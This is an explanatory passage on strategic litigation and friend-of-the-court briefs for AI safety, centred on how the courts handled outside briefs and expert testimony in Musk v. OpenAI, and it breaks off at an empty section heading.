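# Strategic litigation and friend-of-the-court briefs for AI safety

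## What is strategic litigation, and who pursues it for AI safety?

Strategic litigation, also called impact litigation, is court work that lawyers choose for its effect on law, policy or industry conduct beyond the people in the case. An ordinary plaintiff mainly wants compensation, or wants a neighbour to stop doing something, but a strategic litigant cares a good deal about what the judge writes, because other judges will read it and companies will plan around it. American civil rights lawyers made the method famous in the twentieth century with suits against school segregation.

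Since about 2024, a few American nonprofits have used strategic litigation to make AI development safer. Some are concerned with catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death, loss of human control over AI, or extinction. Others started with harms that had already happened, such as the suicide of a teenager who had been confiding in a chatbot.

### How a civil case works

A civil lawsuit begins when a plaintiff files a complaint against a defendant in a trial court. The defendant usually first asks the judge to dismiss it, arguing that the law offers no remedy even if every fact in the complaint is true. If the case survives, the parties enter discovery, in which each side can compel documents and sworn testimony from the other and, by subpoena, from outsiders. Discovery can uncover internal company records that no regulator has requested, but it can also require AI safety advocates to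 hand over their own files. A judge or jury then decides what happened. Most cases settle well before that point, and a settlement produces no ruling on the law.

A plaintiff who wins may receive damages, which are money for harm done, or an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A judge can also grant a preliminary injunction, which stops the conduct while the case is pending. An injunction is more useful for preventing harm, but Eli Barrish, commenting on a proposal to sue AI companies, thought any judgments would almost certainly be for damages. To sue in US federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which requires a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and the court can remedy.

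The losing side can appeal. Appeals judges review whether the trial judge got the law right, and they don't hear witnesses. Their published opinion normally becomes precedent, which the courts below them must follow when the same question comes up again. A trial judge's opinion binds nobody outside the case, though other judges may borrow its reasoning. Federal appeals go from a district court to the court of appeals for its region, or circuit, and in rare cases on to the Supreme Court. The Ninth Circuit matters most for AI because it covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are headquartered.

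People outside a case can address the judges by filing an amicus brief, or "friend of the court" brief. Those who file one, called amici, often need the court's permission, known as leave to file. Their role is limited to submitting the brief, so they cannot demand documents or bring an appeal, and they have no say over a settlement.

*McKinniss v. EcoHealth Alliance*, a case about the origins of COVID-19, illustrates most of these terms. People who had caught the virus or lost relatives to it sued a research nonprofit in a New York trial court, alleging that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. The judge dismissed every claim, including one based on strict liability, which is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. Courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite, but the judge reasoned that laboratory accidents are rare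 and that a laboratory is a proper place for research.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, was more worried about that reasoning than about the result. LASST explained on a forum for effective altruists that later courts might read the opinion to mean that strict liability can never apply to scientific research, however dangerous. Federal policy on the riskiest pathogen experiments covers only federally funded work, so the main restraint on many private laboratories is the prospect of a lawsuit. When the plaintiffs appealed, LASST filed an amicus brief with three experts, Marc Lipsitch, Alina Chan and Filippa Lentzos, as amici. LASST asked the appeals judges to leave future courts free to decide such claims on their facts, and said it was not trying to change who won.

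### Four ways to take part

An advocacy group can sue in its own name or for a client. Suing gives it the most control, since the plaintiff's side picks the claims, gets discovery and decides whether to settle. It is also the most expensive route, and a lawyer who sues for a client owes loyalty to that client, who may prefer a quick settlement to a landmark ruling. In the autumn of 2024, Tech Justice Law, a public-interest law group, sued Character.AI, its two co-founders and Google on behalf of Megan Garcia, whose son had died. The group's *Ensuring AI Safety* describes the suit as the first wrongful death case against an AI chatbot company.

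An amicus brief costs far less than a lawsuit and requires no injured client. But amici depend on somebody else's lawsuit. They file after the parties have framed the dispute, and if the parties settle, the court never rules on the brief's arguments.

Advocates can also petition officials who have the power to sue. They usually petition a state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who supervises charities and can often bring claims that private groups cannot. In 2025 a coalition called Not For Private Gain, which LASST helped to organise, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware about OpenAI's restructuring from a capped-profit company under a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit). An attorney general may negotiate in private and settle the matter without going before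 a judge, which can be quicker than a lawsuit but sets no precedent.

The remaining option is to support other people's cases with drafting, research or experts. LASST helped write the amicus brief that another nonprofit, Encode, submitted in *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk's federal suit over OpenAI's nonprofit mission. LASST also files public records requests and follows cases in which it has no role, such as *Mobley v. Workday*, which bears on whether a company that deploys an AI agent is legally responsible for what the agent does. Its staff found from corporate filings that xAI, Musk's AI company, was no longer a public benefit corporation, despite what it had told the public and at least one court. Lawyers can use such findings in cases that LASST hasn't joined.

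### How the field began

Much of the early money and staff for work on catastrophic AI risk came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. For years its members generally saw little point in legal work. A participant in the interview study *Existential Advocacy* (Bliss, 2024) summed up the old attitude as "litigation is useless, law is useless". Law students who asked for advice were told to take high-paying jobs and donate the salary. The quote is one anonymous person's recollection, and Bliss reports that opinion had already shifted by the time of the study. The attitude was also not universal. Barrish's comment pointed to Legal Impact for Chickens, an animal-welfare group, as a model for strategic litigation by effective altruists.

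According to the EA Forum's *Legal Priorities Project*, an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School came up with the idea for a legal research organisation around 2018, and the Legal Priorities Project opened in 2020. It began as an academic venture, meant to produce work that scholars could cite and teachers could assign. Litigation was on its agenda only as a research topic. Its annual report for 2022 listed, among questions still to research, which legal strategies "(such as litigation)" deserved priority against catastrophic biological risk.

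Biology came before AI for practical reasons. Bliss, who observed the project from inside, found that its staff already thought AI highly important and neglected but saw less that lawyers could do about it, whereas a laboratory leak seemed like something a court could deal with. In notes on a talk Bliss gave in January 2023, the student group McGill EA x Law wrote that litigators were looking into liability for dangerous laboratories, dangerous publications and companies that synthesise DNA to order. The group also wrote that the Legal Priorities Project had recently turned from scholarship towards advocacy and policy. The Project later turned to AI, as openings for legal and political action appeared, and renamed itself the Institute for Law and AI. LASST followed a similar course. It described the *McKinniss* brief as the first of its pathogen project, and its best-known work since then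 has concerned OpenAI.

### The organisations

LASST comes closest to a law office for catastrophic risk. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, spent more than fifteen years as a commercial litigator at Quinn Emanuel, which later represented the *McKinniss* amici free of charge. *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* (2026), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, describes LASST as the "first impact-litigation nonprofit" devoted to safe AI development and credits Whitmer with a recent amicus brief in one of the first lawsuits over AI agents. The word "first" comes from a speaker's biography and should be read narrowly, because Tech Justice Law was already suing over unsafe AI products in 2024. LASST has a stronger claim to being the first such group to focus mainly on catastrophic risk.

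LASST is small. Lucido, a service that compiles nonprofits' tax filings, lists its revenue as $756,000 and its assets as $668,000 for the 2024 filing year, with three officers, one of them paid. LASST's job notice *Lawyer* (2026) describes the organization as a small team and offers $150,000 to $180,000 for a mid-level lawyer, which would equal about 20% to 24% of the revenue in that filing. According to Tech Policy Press, LASST's senior counsel, Ben Rashkovich, came from the technology enforcement division of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency.

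Encode is an advocacy group that sometimes goes to court. Sneha Revanur founded it as Encode Justice around 2020. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, the host recalled that Encode began by focusing on immediate harms, such as the use of AI in criminal justice, and said that Revanur now worries especially about existential risks. Most of Encode's achievements are in legislation, where it helped pass AI safety laws in California and New York. The Midas Project is a watchdog that campaigns to hold AI companies to their public commitments. It contributes to legal disputes mainly through research and publicity that lawyers and officials can use.

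The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) mostly stays out of court. Its *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* describes it as an independent think tank that researches and advises on the legal problems AI raises. Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, recommends LawAI to donors because lawmakers need help writing AI rules that are clear and can withstand legal challenge. Such help is preventive litigation work, since a well-drafted statute is easier to defend when a company challenges it in court.

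Tech Justice Law and the Center for Humane Technology instead work on cases where people have already been harmed, so neither needs to persuade a judge that AI might one day escape human control. Tech Justice Law holds that conduct that would be illegal or dangerous in a person should not escape the law just because software carries it out. It relies on old doctrines such as product liability and consumer protection, and its clients have injuries that any court would recognise. The Center for Humane Technology, known for its criticism of social media, supplies technical expertise to lawyers in such cases, including Garcia's.

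The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, is a newer entrant with a different outlook. It is recruiting litigators for a project called Frontier Legal Defense, which opposes concentration of power and rent-seeking by established companies, but also government overreach in AI. The project could well oppose LASST in court, then, when a company challenges a state safety law.

Several of these groups share a funder, Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype. Tallinn distributes money through a process in which outside evaluators score applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) listed $278,000 for LASST, $50,000 for Encode and $31,000 for The Midas Project. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) listed $516,000 for Encode, $468,000 for the Center for Humane Technology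 and $150,000 for LASST, a third of it on condition that other donors gave too. Some of these recommended sums may never have been paid. LASST's share was about 1.5% of the total recommended in 2024 and under 0.5% in 2025. The Foundation for American Innovation's recommendations were much larger than LASST's, at $518,000 in 2024 and $777,000 in 2025, although that money was for the foundation as a whole.

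So even donors who take catastrophic risk seriously spend only a small share of their money on litigation. Lawyers have not joined the work in large numbers either. In July 2026, a barrister with more than ten years in litigation and human rights was still arguing, in *What Lawyers Can Do for AI Safety*, that the profession "needs to be stirred into action".

### The main cases

The table gives the date the advocates acted, which is often later than the start of the case. *McKinniss* concerns pathogens, but it is included because LASST's court work on catastrophic risk began with that case. The entry for *xAI v. Bonta* draws on a page about the brief from S.T.O.P. (2026), a privacy group.

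| Date | Case or matter | Subject | Advocates' role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | *McKinniss v. EcoHealth Alliance*, New York appeals court | Strict liability for dangerous pathogen research | LASST filed an amicus brief with three experts |
| Autumn 2024 | *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, federal trial court in Florida | A teenager's death after using a chatbot | Tech Justice Law represented the mother; the Center for Humane Technology gave technical advice |
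| December 2024 | *Musk v. OpenAI*, federal trial court in California | OpenAI's nonprofit mission | Encode submitted an amicus brief, which LASST helped to write |
| 2025 | OpenAI's restructuring, before the attorneys general of California and Delaware | Protection of OpenAI's charitable purpose | LASST helped to organise the Not For Private Gain coalition, and Whitmer co-wrote its open letters |
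| Summer 2026 | *xAI v. Bonta*, Ninth Circuit | California's law requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data | LASST filed an amicus brief defending the law, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups |

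## What did outside briefs argue in Musk v. OpenAI, and how did the court treat them?

Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015, gave it more than $44 million and left in 2018. In August 2024 he sued it in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in Oakland. According to the court's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Musk alleged that two co-founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, had won his donations by promising a charity that would put people before profit, and had then built a business that enriched themselves and Microsoft, a major investor. By November 2024 the complaint contained twenty-six claims, and Musk's company xAI had joined as a plaintiff. Safety advocates cared mostly about the claim for breach of a charitable trust, a legal duty to use assets for the charitable purpose for which they were given. If Musk's donations had created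 such a trust, OpenAI might have no right to turn itself into an ordinary business.

The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, thought the full case was unlikely to be ready for trial before 2027 or 2028, and OpenAI could finish its restructuring long before then. So on 29 November 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction. To get one, a plaintiff must normally show that they will probably win the case, that waiting for trial would cause irreparable harm, that the balance of hardship favours an injunction, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. The Ninth Circuit lets a strong showing on one point make up for a weaker showing on another, provided the plaintiff's case raises at least serious questions.

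The public interest requirement gave outside groups a relevant issue to address. Musk and OpenAI would probably argue about what they had promised each other, but a group such as Encode could tell the judge how the case might affect everyone else.

### Encode's argument

Encode asked for leave to file on 27 December 2024. Tyler Whitmer of LASST, then at a private firm, signed as its lead counsel. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) records that Musk's side consented and that OpenAI and Microsoft did not, which left the decision to Judge Gonzalez Rogers. Whitmer cited an earlier case in which she had admitted amicus briefs. Encode supported only the part of Musk's motion that asked to stop the restructuring and took no side on his antitrust claims.

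Encode's argument began with Ninth Circuit precedent, which requires a judge to consider the public interest when an injunction would affect people beyond the parties. Encode therefore needed to show that AI safety was a matter of public interest. It quoted a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and pointed out that Altman had signed it. It also said that algorithmic bias, disinformation and lost jobs already gave the public reason to care about safe development, so it didn't ask the judge to accept that AI might kill everyone. It cited polls, including one from the Pew Research Center in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 10% were more excited than concerned.

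The polls were evidence that people worry about AI, but not that an injunction against OpenAI would make AI safer, so the rest of the brief had to connect safety to OpenAI's corporate form.

Encode first argued that nonprofit control made OpenAI's mission a legal commitment. At the time, a charity controlled the companies that developed OpenAI's technology. The charity had told the US tax authorities that its mission was to build AI that safely benefits humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate [a] financial return". In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the people who control a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. OpenAI's charity was a Delaware corporation, so its directors had to put the mission first.

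A public benefit corporation would owe a weaker duty, because its directors would have to balance the mission against profit. Under Delaware's statute, they also owe no duty to members of the public on account of the company's stated benefit. Encode concluded that OpenAI's professed duty to humanity would "evaporate". Its summary omitted that directors must also consider the people affected by the company's conduct. This does little to weaken the argument, because directors owe those people no duty under the statute either.

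Members of the public could not easily have enforced the old duty themselves, though. In Delaware, the attorney general enforces such duties on behalf of a charity's beneficiaries. Delaware News (2025), the state's official news service, describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The public therefore stood to lose a duty that a state official could enforce on its behalf.

Encode then named two safeguards that it expected the restructuring to weaken or remove:

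- **The promise to stop competing.** OpenAI's Charter, its public statement of principles, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human being. If a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with the rival and start helping it. Encode asked how a company that had to seek a return for investors could lawfully do that.
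- **The power to cancel equity.** In a text message from October 2022, which OpenAI had itself published, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure let the board cancel all equity if safety required it. Encode said that a nonprofit without control could not do so.

The second safeguard is the stronger example because it was a definite power and Altman himself had described its purpose. The promise to help a rival was vaguer, since the clause Encode quoted doesn't define a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" or specify who decides whether a rival qualifies.

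Finally, Encode argued that control over AGI was itself a charitable asset and that no price for it would be fair. This addressed a defense that OpenAI could have raised, which was that a charity can ordinarily sell what it owns for a fair price and the nonprofit would receive valuable shares in exchange for control. Encode relied on OpenAI's own predictions. The company had warned investors that money might have an uncertain role in a world with AGI, and Altman had said that AGI would be built only once. Anyone who doubts those predictions can still put a price on control, but OpenAI would have found it awkward to do so in court because it would have had to play down claims it had made to investors.

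Encode's brief did not discuss whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, an omission that later mattered a good deal. It relied on the duties that Delaware imposes on every charity's directors. Those duties exist regardless of what Musk and Altman wrote to each other in 2015, whereas Musk's claim depended heavily on those exchanges.

Encode (2024) announced the brief with supporting statements from the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Russell said that the nonprofit board would be giving up its ability to stop OpenAI from exposing humanity to existential risk. The statements appeared in the press release, not in the brief, whose only amicus was Encode, so they were aimed more at the public than at the judge. Microsoft filed an opposition to Encode. Gonzalez Rogers still accepted the brief, according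 to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a close reading of the case posted on the Effective Altruism Forum by a pseudonymous non-lawyer.

### Briefs from Delaware and the federal government

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also filed an amicus brief, which Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported on 2 January. Jennings took no position on whether the judge should grant an injunction. She filed the brief to tell the judge that her office was already reviewing the restructuring. The review began in October 2024 and ended a year later.

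In the brief, which the forum post quotes at length, Jennings told the judge that her office was examining whether the restructuring would impair OpenAI's charitable purpose and whether any new for-profit company would keep to that purpose. It was also examining whether the directors were meeting their duties and, if Delaware's "entire fairness" test applied, whether the price and process were fair. If the answers were unsatisfactory, Jennings could ask OpenAI to change the terms, or she could seek an injunction herself.

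On its face, the brief only gave information. The post's author wondered whether Jennings was also signalling who should decide, and the text gives some support for that, since she described her office as well placed to judge how to serve the charity's beneficiaries. Musk's lawyers took the brief as a suggestion that Delaware's review would be enough. They replied that the state could not protect Musk or xAI and had no special competence in federal law. They also complained that Delaware had acted late, as Mealey's reported in *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025).

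The Delaware brief partly supported Encode's position. Jennings treated the fate of OpenAI's mission as a serious question of charity law and cited *Oberly v. Kirby*, the case Encode relied on. But she also gave the judge a reason to think that the public already had a representative, with more power than a private donor.

On 10 January 2025 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission also submitted a statement of interest, a brief in which the government gives a court its view of the law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025) covers only competition law. Musk had complained that people linked to Microsoft had sat in OpenAI's boardroom, and OpenAI answered that they had since left. The agencies argued that a departure does not by itself defeat such a claim. They took no position on the restructuring.

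### The March 2025 ruling

On 4 March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers denied all four of Musk's requests.

| What Musk asked the judge to stop | Legal ground | Why the request failed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements not to invest in OpenAI's competitors | Federal antitrust law | Musk himself had no standing, and xAI offered too little evidence of an illegal agreement or irreparable harm |
| Shared directors or observers between Microsoft and OpenAI | Federal antitrust law | The plaintiffs had no standing, because the overlaps had ended before they raised the claim |
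| OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit, or the transfer of its important assets | Breach of charitable trust | The judge could not yet tell whether a trust existed |
| OpenAI's business with companies in which a defendant had a financial stake | California law on self-dealing | The statute did not give Musk or his co-plaintiff Shivon Zilis the right to sue |

Encode had supported only the third request, which came closest to succeeding. Musk had no signed contract or document setting conditions on his gifts, and he relied largely on emails. In September 2017, for example, he told Altman and others that he would stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to remaining a nonprofit, and Altman answered that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. OpenAI pointed to evidence that Musk had himself considered turning it into a for-profit. Gonzalez Rogers called Musk's chance of winning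 on this claim a "toss-up".

The judge then considered the public interest, the subject of Encode's brief. She wrote that if a trust existed, preventing or remedying a breach of it would be in the public interest. She looked for the charity's purpose in OpenAI's certificates of incorporation, which describe a corporation "not organized for the private gain of any person" whose purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The technology was to benefit the public, and OpenAI was to make it open source "when applicable". She accepted that an injunction would benefit the public to the extent that a for-profit structure put those aims at risk. She also agreed that spending the public's money on a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit causes irreparable harm.

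None of that reasoning concerns AI safety, and a judge could have written much the same about a charitable hospital whose managers wanted to turn it into a business. Encode had asked the court to consider the dangers of AGI when weighing the public interest, and Gonzalez Rogers neither accepted nor rejected that argument.

The order also cites none of the outside briefs. Judges read more than they cite, so Encode's brief may still have influenced Judge Gonzalez Rogers, but the sources she used suggest it didn't. Encode had quoted OpenAI's Charter, its tax return and its registration with California, while she quoted the certificates of incorporation from the plaintiffs' exhibits and credited the point to the plaintiffs. She didn't mention the federal agencies either, even though she rejected the claim about shared directors after distinguishing two precedents that both Musk and the agencies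 had relied on. Her silence therefore doesn't show that she was snubbing safety advocates in particular.

Encode's argument might have helped with a problem that defeated Musk's request. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, a toss-up on the merits can be enough if the other factors are strong, but Gonzalez Rogers held that here the other factors depended on the merits. Without a trust there could be no breach, and so no public interest in preventing one. Encode's argument from Delaware charity law did not depend on a trust created by Musk's gifts. But Encode was only an amicus and had no claim of its own for the judge to decide.

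Observers disagreed about how much the ruling had hurt OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) welcomed it as the defeat of Musk's attempt to slow the company down for his own benefit. Joseph Grundfest, quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), thought the judge had concluded that there might well be a trust and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that she wanted more evidence. The journalist Garrison Lovely believed that the judge had gone out of her way to signal that the central claim could have merit, and noted that state attorneys general undoubtedly had standing to bring it.

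*A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* argued that safety advocates were reading too much into the order, and the order's text supports this on most points. The judge prefaced her remarks on the public interest and the balance of hardship with "if a trust was created" or similar words. Lovely had described Musk's standing as uncertain, but the judge found it sufficient for the motion on the charitable trust claim. The sentence about spending the public's money is the best evidence for the more hopeful reading because it contains no "if", as the post acknowledged.

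Gonzalez Rogers offered to hold an early trial on the charitable trust claim in the autumn of 2025, citing the public interest at stake. Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, told Lovely that a pending trial would make it harder for OpenAI to restructure quickly.

### The former employees' brief

On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a friend-of-the-court brief opposing OpenAI and Microsoft's request to dismiss the lawsuit. The court had already decided the injunction motion. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, reported that most of the twelve had worked on AI safety or policy. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented them, and Eugene Volokh, also a legal scholar, served as local counsel.

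The former employees could describe OpenAI from the inside, whereas Encode had worked from published documents. Between them they had worked there from 2018 to 2024, and The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* gives the fullest account of what they told the court. They said that nonprofit control had been a critical condition of their joining, and that OpenAI had used it to recruit people who worried about AI safety. Some of those recruits, they said, had turned down Google or Anthropic because they trusted a nonprofit to keep development ethical. They also cited Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023 that the nonprofit's main beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors.

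From this they argued that removing the nonprofit's control would betray the trust of employees and donors and contradict OpenAI's mission. Like Encode, they relied on the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival. They also argued that if a rival were ahead, shareholders in control of OpenAI would want it to race to catch up, and it might neglect safety to do so.

One of the twelve, Todor Markov, added a sworn declaration about Altman. OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned. Until documents with his signature came to light, Altman denied knowing about the agreements. Markov concluded that Altman had lied to employees and was probably misleading them about the Charter too. In Markov's view, the Charter was a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff and placed no real check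 on the company.

That declaration weakened the brief's case for the Charter. The twelve presented the Charter and nonprofit control as protections worth saving, but Markov swore that the Charter had never restrained anyone. If that was true, the public had less to lose from the restructuring than the brief suggested. The two positions can be reconciled, because a court or an attorney general can still use a charity's legal duties even when its managers have ignored them. But a lawyer for OpenAI could have used the tension effectively against the brief.

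Markov's own interests also conflicted. By then he worked for Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, but he told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. On social media he said that the brief was about the public interest and had nothing to do with Musk.

OpenAI did not directly address the accusations against Altman. It said that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. It said it was only turning its existing for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, the form used by xAI and by Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked. According to Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure*, OpenAI argued that it had to end the nonprofit's control to raise money from investors, and that the nonprofit's stake would grow in value and pay for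 its charitable work. A $40 billion funding round depended on completing the change by the end of the year.

This reply did not answer the former employees' main objection, which was that the nonprofit would lose control, not that it would disappear. A nonprofit can become very rich without having any say over how a company develops AI. The comparison with Anthropic and xAI was also incomplete, because neither company had started out as a charity.

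### Why the judge accepted one brief and refused the other

*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025), issued on 1 May 2025, refused the former employees leave to file their proposed brief. Gonzalez Rogers explained in one sentence that the brief "contains factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues she needed to resolve.

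The judge's reasons make sense because the motions to dismiss required her to take Musk's factual allegations as true, so more evidence that OpenAI had made promises could not change the analysis. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Eugene Volokh's legal blog, stressed that the order did not decide whether anyone had broken a promise or committed fraud.

A good part of Musk's lawsuit survived, as the former employees had wanted, though he did not need their help. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his racketeering claims and his claim that the emails formed an express contract. But she let him pursue a claim that the parties' conduct had created an implied contract, Courthouse News reported.

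Encode had filed at a better time. In December 2024 the judge had to decide whether an injunction would serve the public interest, which was the question Encode addressed, and she could consider facts as well as law. By April she had ruled on the injunction, and the motions to dismiss did not require her to weigh the public interest.

Commenters on *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v*, a post on the forum LessWrong, debated whether the contents of the two briefs mattered more than the timing. One argued that Encode had offered a perspective that neither Musk nor OpenAI could, while the former employees had recounted meetings, memos and promises. The commenter said that Musk could have obtained evidence from the employees directly if he wanted those facts in the case, and that putting them in an amicus brief went around the rules of evidence. The original poster was not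 persuaded, since Encode had also offered facts, including opinion polls.

The two briefs contained different kinds of facts. Encode's brief quoted polls and OpenAI's own public documents, which a judge can consider without deciding who is telling the truth. The former employees' brief described what OpenAI's leaders had said and done, which was central to the dispute, and one of them, Markov, accused Altman of lying. OpenAI would have been entitled to question Markov about that under oath, but an amicus brief gives the other side no chance to do so.

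Other explanations are weaker. The post's author wondered whether everyone had consented to Encode's brief, but OpenAI and Microsoft had refused. The lawyers' prominence doesn't explain the result either, since few amici can call on two law professors as well known as Lessig and Volokh.

Timing probably explains most of the difference, although the judge's short explanation cited both the factual content and the motions before her. A later case in the same district, Anthropic's 2026 suit against the US Department of War, is consistent with this. While a preliminary injunction request was pending, a different judge granted five requests to file amicus briefs at once. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs* (2026) also let anyone else file on the injunction by a deadline without asking permission. Two quite different cases before different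 judges are not enough to establish a rule, but an injunction motion does give outsiders a more natural subject to address.

The former employees might therefore have done better to file in December, when Encode did, or to give their evidence to Musk's lawyers in time for the injunction motion. The lawyers would have needed to submit that evidence early enough for OpenAI to respond. In her March ruling, Gonzalez Rogers disregarded declarations that Musk's side had submitted with its final written argument, because OpenAI had no proper chance to answer them.

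The evidence the judge turned away in May was better suited to a trial. In January 2026 she sent the case to a jury, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. A former employee who wanted the jurors to hear what OpenAI had promised its staff would need to testify and take questions from OpenAI's lawyers.

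## How did Musk v. OpenAI end, and how much of the safety argument was heard?

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. It covered only the claims Gonzalez Rogers had chosen to hear early, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*. She left Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims for later. Three claims went to the jury. Two were against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The third was that Microsoft had knowingly helped with the breach.

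### What Musk had to prove

For the first claim, Musk had to show that he had meant to create a trust, that he had put property into it, that its purpose was charitable, and that OpenAI had broken its terms. The terms were the hardest part to prove. On 15 January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the case without a trial. Her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw) explains that a gift for an institution's general purposes creates no trust, while a gift for something specific, such as medical research, does. Musk said he had donated on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and that it be open source. OpenAI's lawyers answered that the donations came with no conditions. The order put the donations at about $38 million, less than the $44 million figure used earlier in the case.

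Neither condition was about safety. Musk's lawyers could argue that a nonprofit would develop AI more carefully than a business, but they could win without proving that, or that OpenAI had built anything dangerous.

To prove unjust enrichment, Musk had to show that the defendants had received a benefit and unjustly kept it at his expense. He based this claim on an implied agreement that OpenAI allegedly broke. Against Microsoft, he had to prove that the company actually knew of OpenAI's breach and did not just vaguely suspect it.

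### The dispute over Stuart Russell

Musk's only expert on AI technology was Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had publicly supported Encode's brief. Russell proposed to give the jury four opinions:

1. AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
2. Without more investment and progress in understanding and controlling AI, it poses substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider disruption.
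3. Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite those risks.
4. If nobody deals with the risks adequately, they could become catastrophic.

OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Stuart Russell altogether. Federal judges screen expert witnesses for relevance and reliable methods, and can also exclude evidence that is much more likely to prejudice a jury than to inform it. OpenAI's motion described Russell as a "prominent AI doomer" with speculative and alarmist views, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The Midas Project pointed out that Russell and Altman had both signed the statement on extinction risk that Encode had quoted. That was embarrassing for OpenAI, but a company can take a risk seriously and still argue that a particular expert has no reliable way to measure it.

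OpenAI's lawyer made roughly that argument at a hearing on 13 March. According to Local News Matters, he said that Russell had put the existential risk at 1% to 3% a year over ten years, which would compound to about 10% to 26%. He said the figure had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for their own families. Musk's lawyers did not defend any number and said they had cited industry leaders' estimates only to show that a risk existed.

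In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued on 25 March, Gonzalez Rogers allowed the first three opinions. She noted that Russell had studied AI for nearly fifty years and that his views on its risks could help jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. She did not think it mattered that he had not assessed OpenAI's own safety practices.

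She excluded the fourth opinion because it relied on other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction, which Russell did not adopt as his own. An expert may not simply pass on hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as true. She also found that, to the extent the opinion rested on those unsupported figures, its danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value. An expert who had worked out an estimate and could defend it would have had a better answer to the hearsay objection.

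But when Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, raised the matter again on 30 April, the judge gave a broader reason. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said (NTD, *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*, 2026). She added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day. Better statistics would not have overcome that objection, because no claim before the jury depended on how dangerous AI was.

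She also used the argument against Musk. Fortune (2026) quoted her as telling Molo that, despite the risks, his client was "creating a company that is in the exact same space". She said she suspected that plenty of people would not want to put humanity's future in Musk's hands.

Russell testified on Monday 4 May that the risks of AI included cybersecurity threats and misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported his view that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big and growing advantage, and SecurityWeek reported his warning that the "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity. His testimony gave jurors a reason to care whether investors or a charity controlled OpenAI, but, as eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* pointed out, it did not show that OpenAI had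 breached a specific founding commitment. His warning about racing also applied to xAI as much as to OpenAI.

The jury did hear that AI might destroy humanity, because Musk had testified earlier in the trial that AI could cure diseases and make everyone wealthy, "but it could also kill everyone". The judge's ruling kept the scientist from explaining the claim, so jurors heard it mainly from a party to the case who owned a competing AI company.

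### What else the case made public

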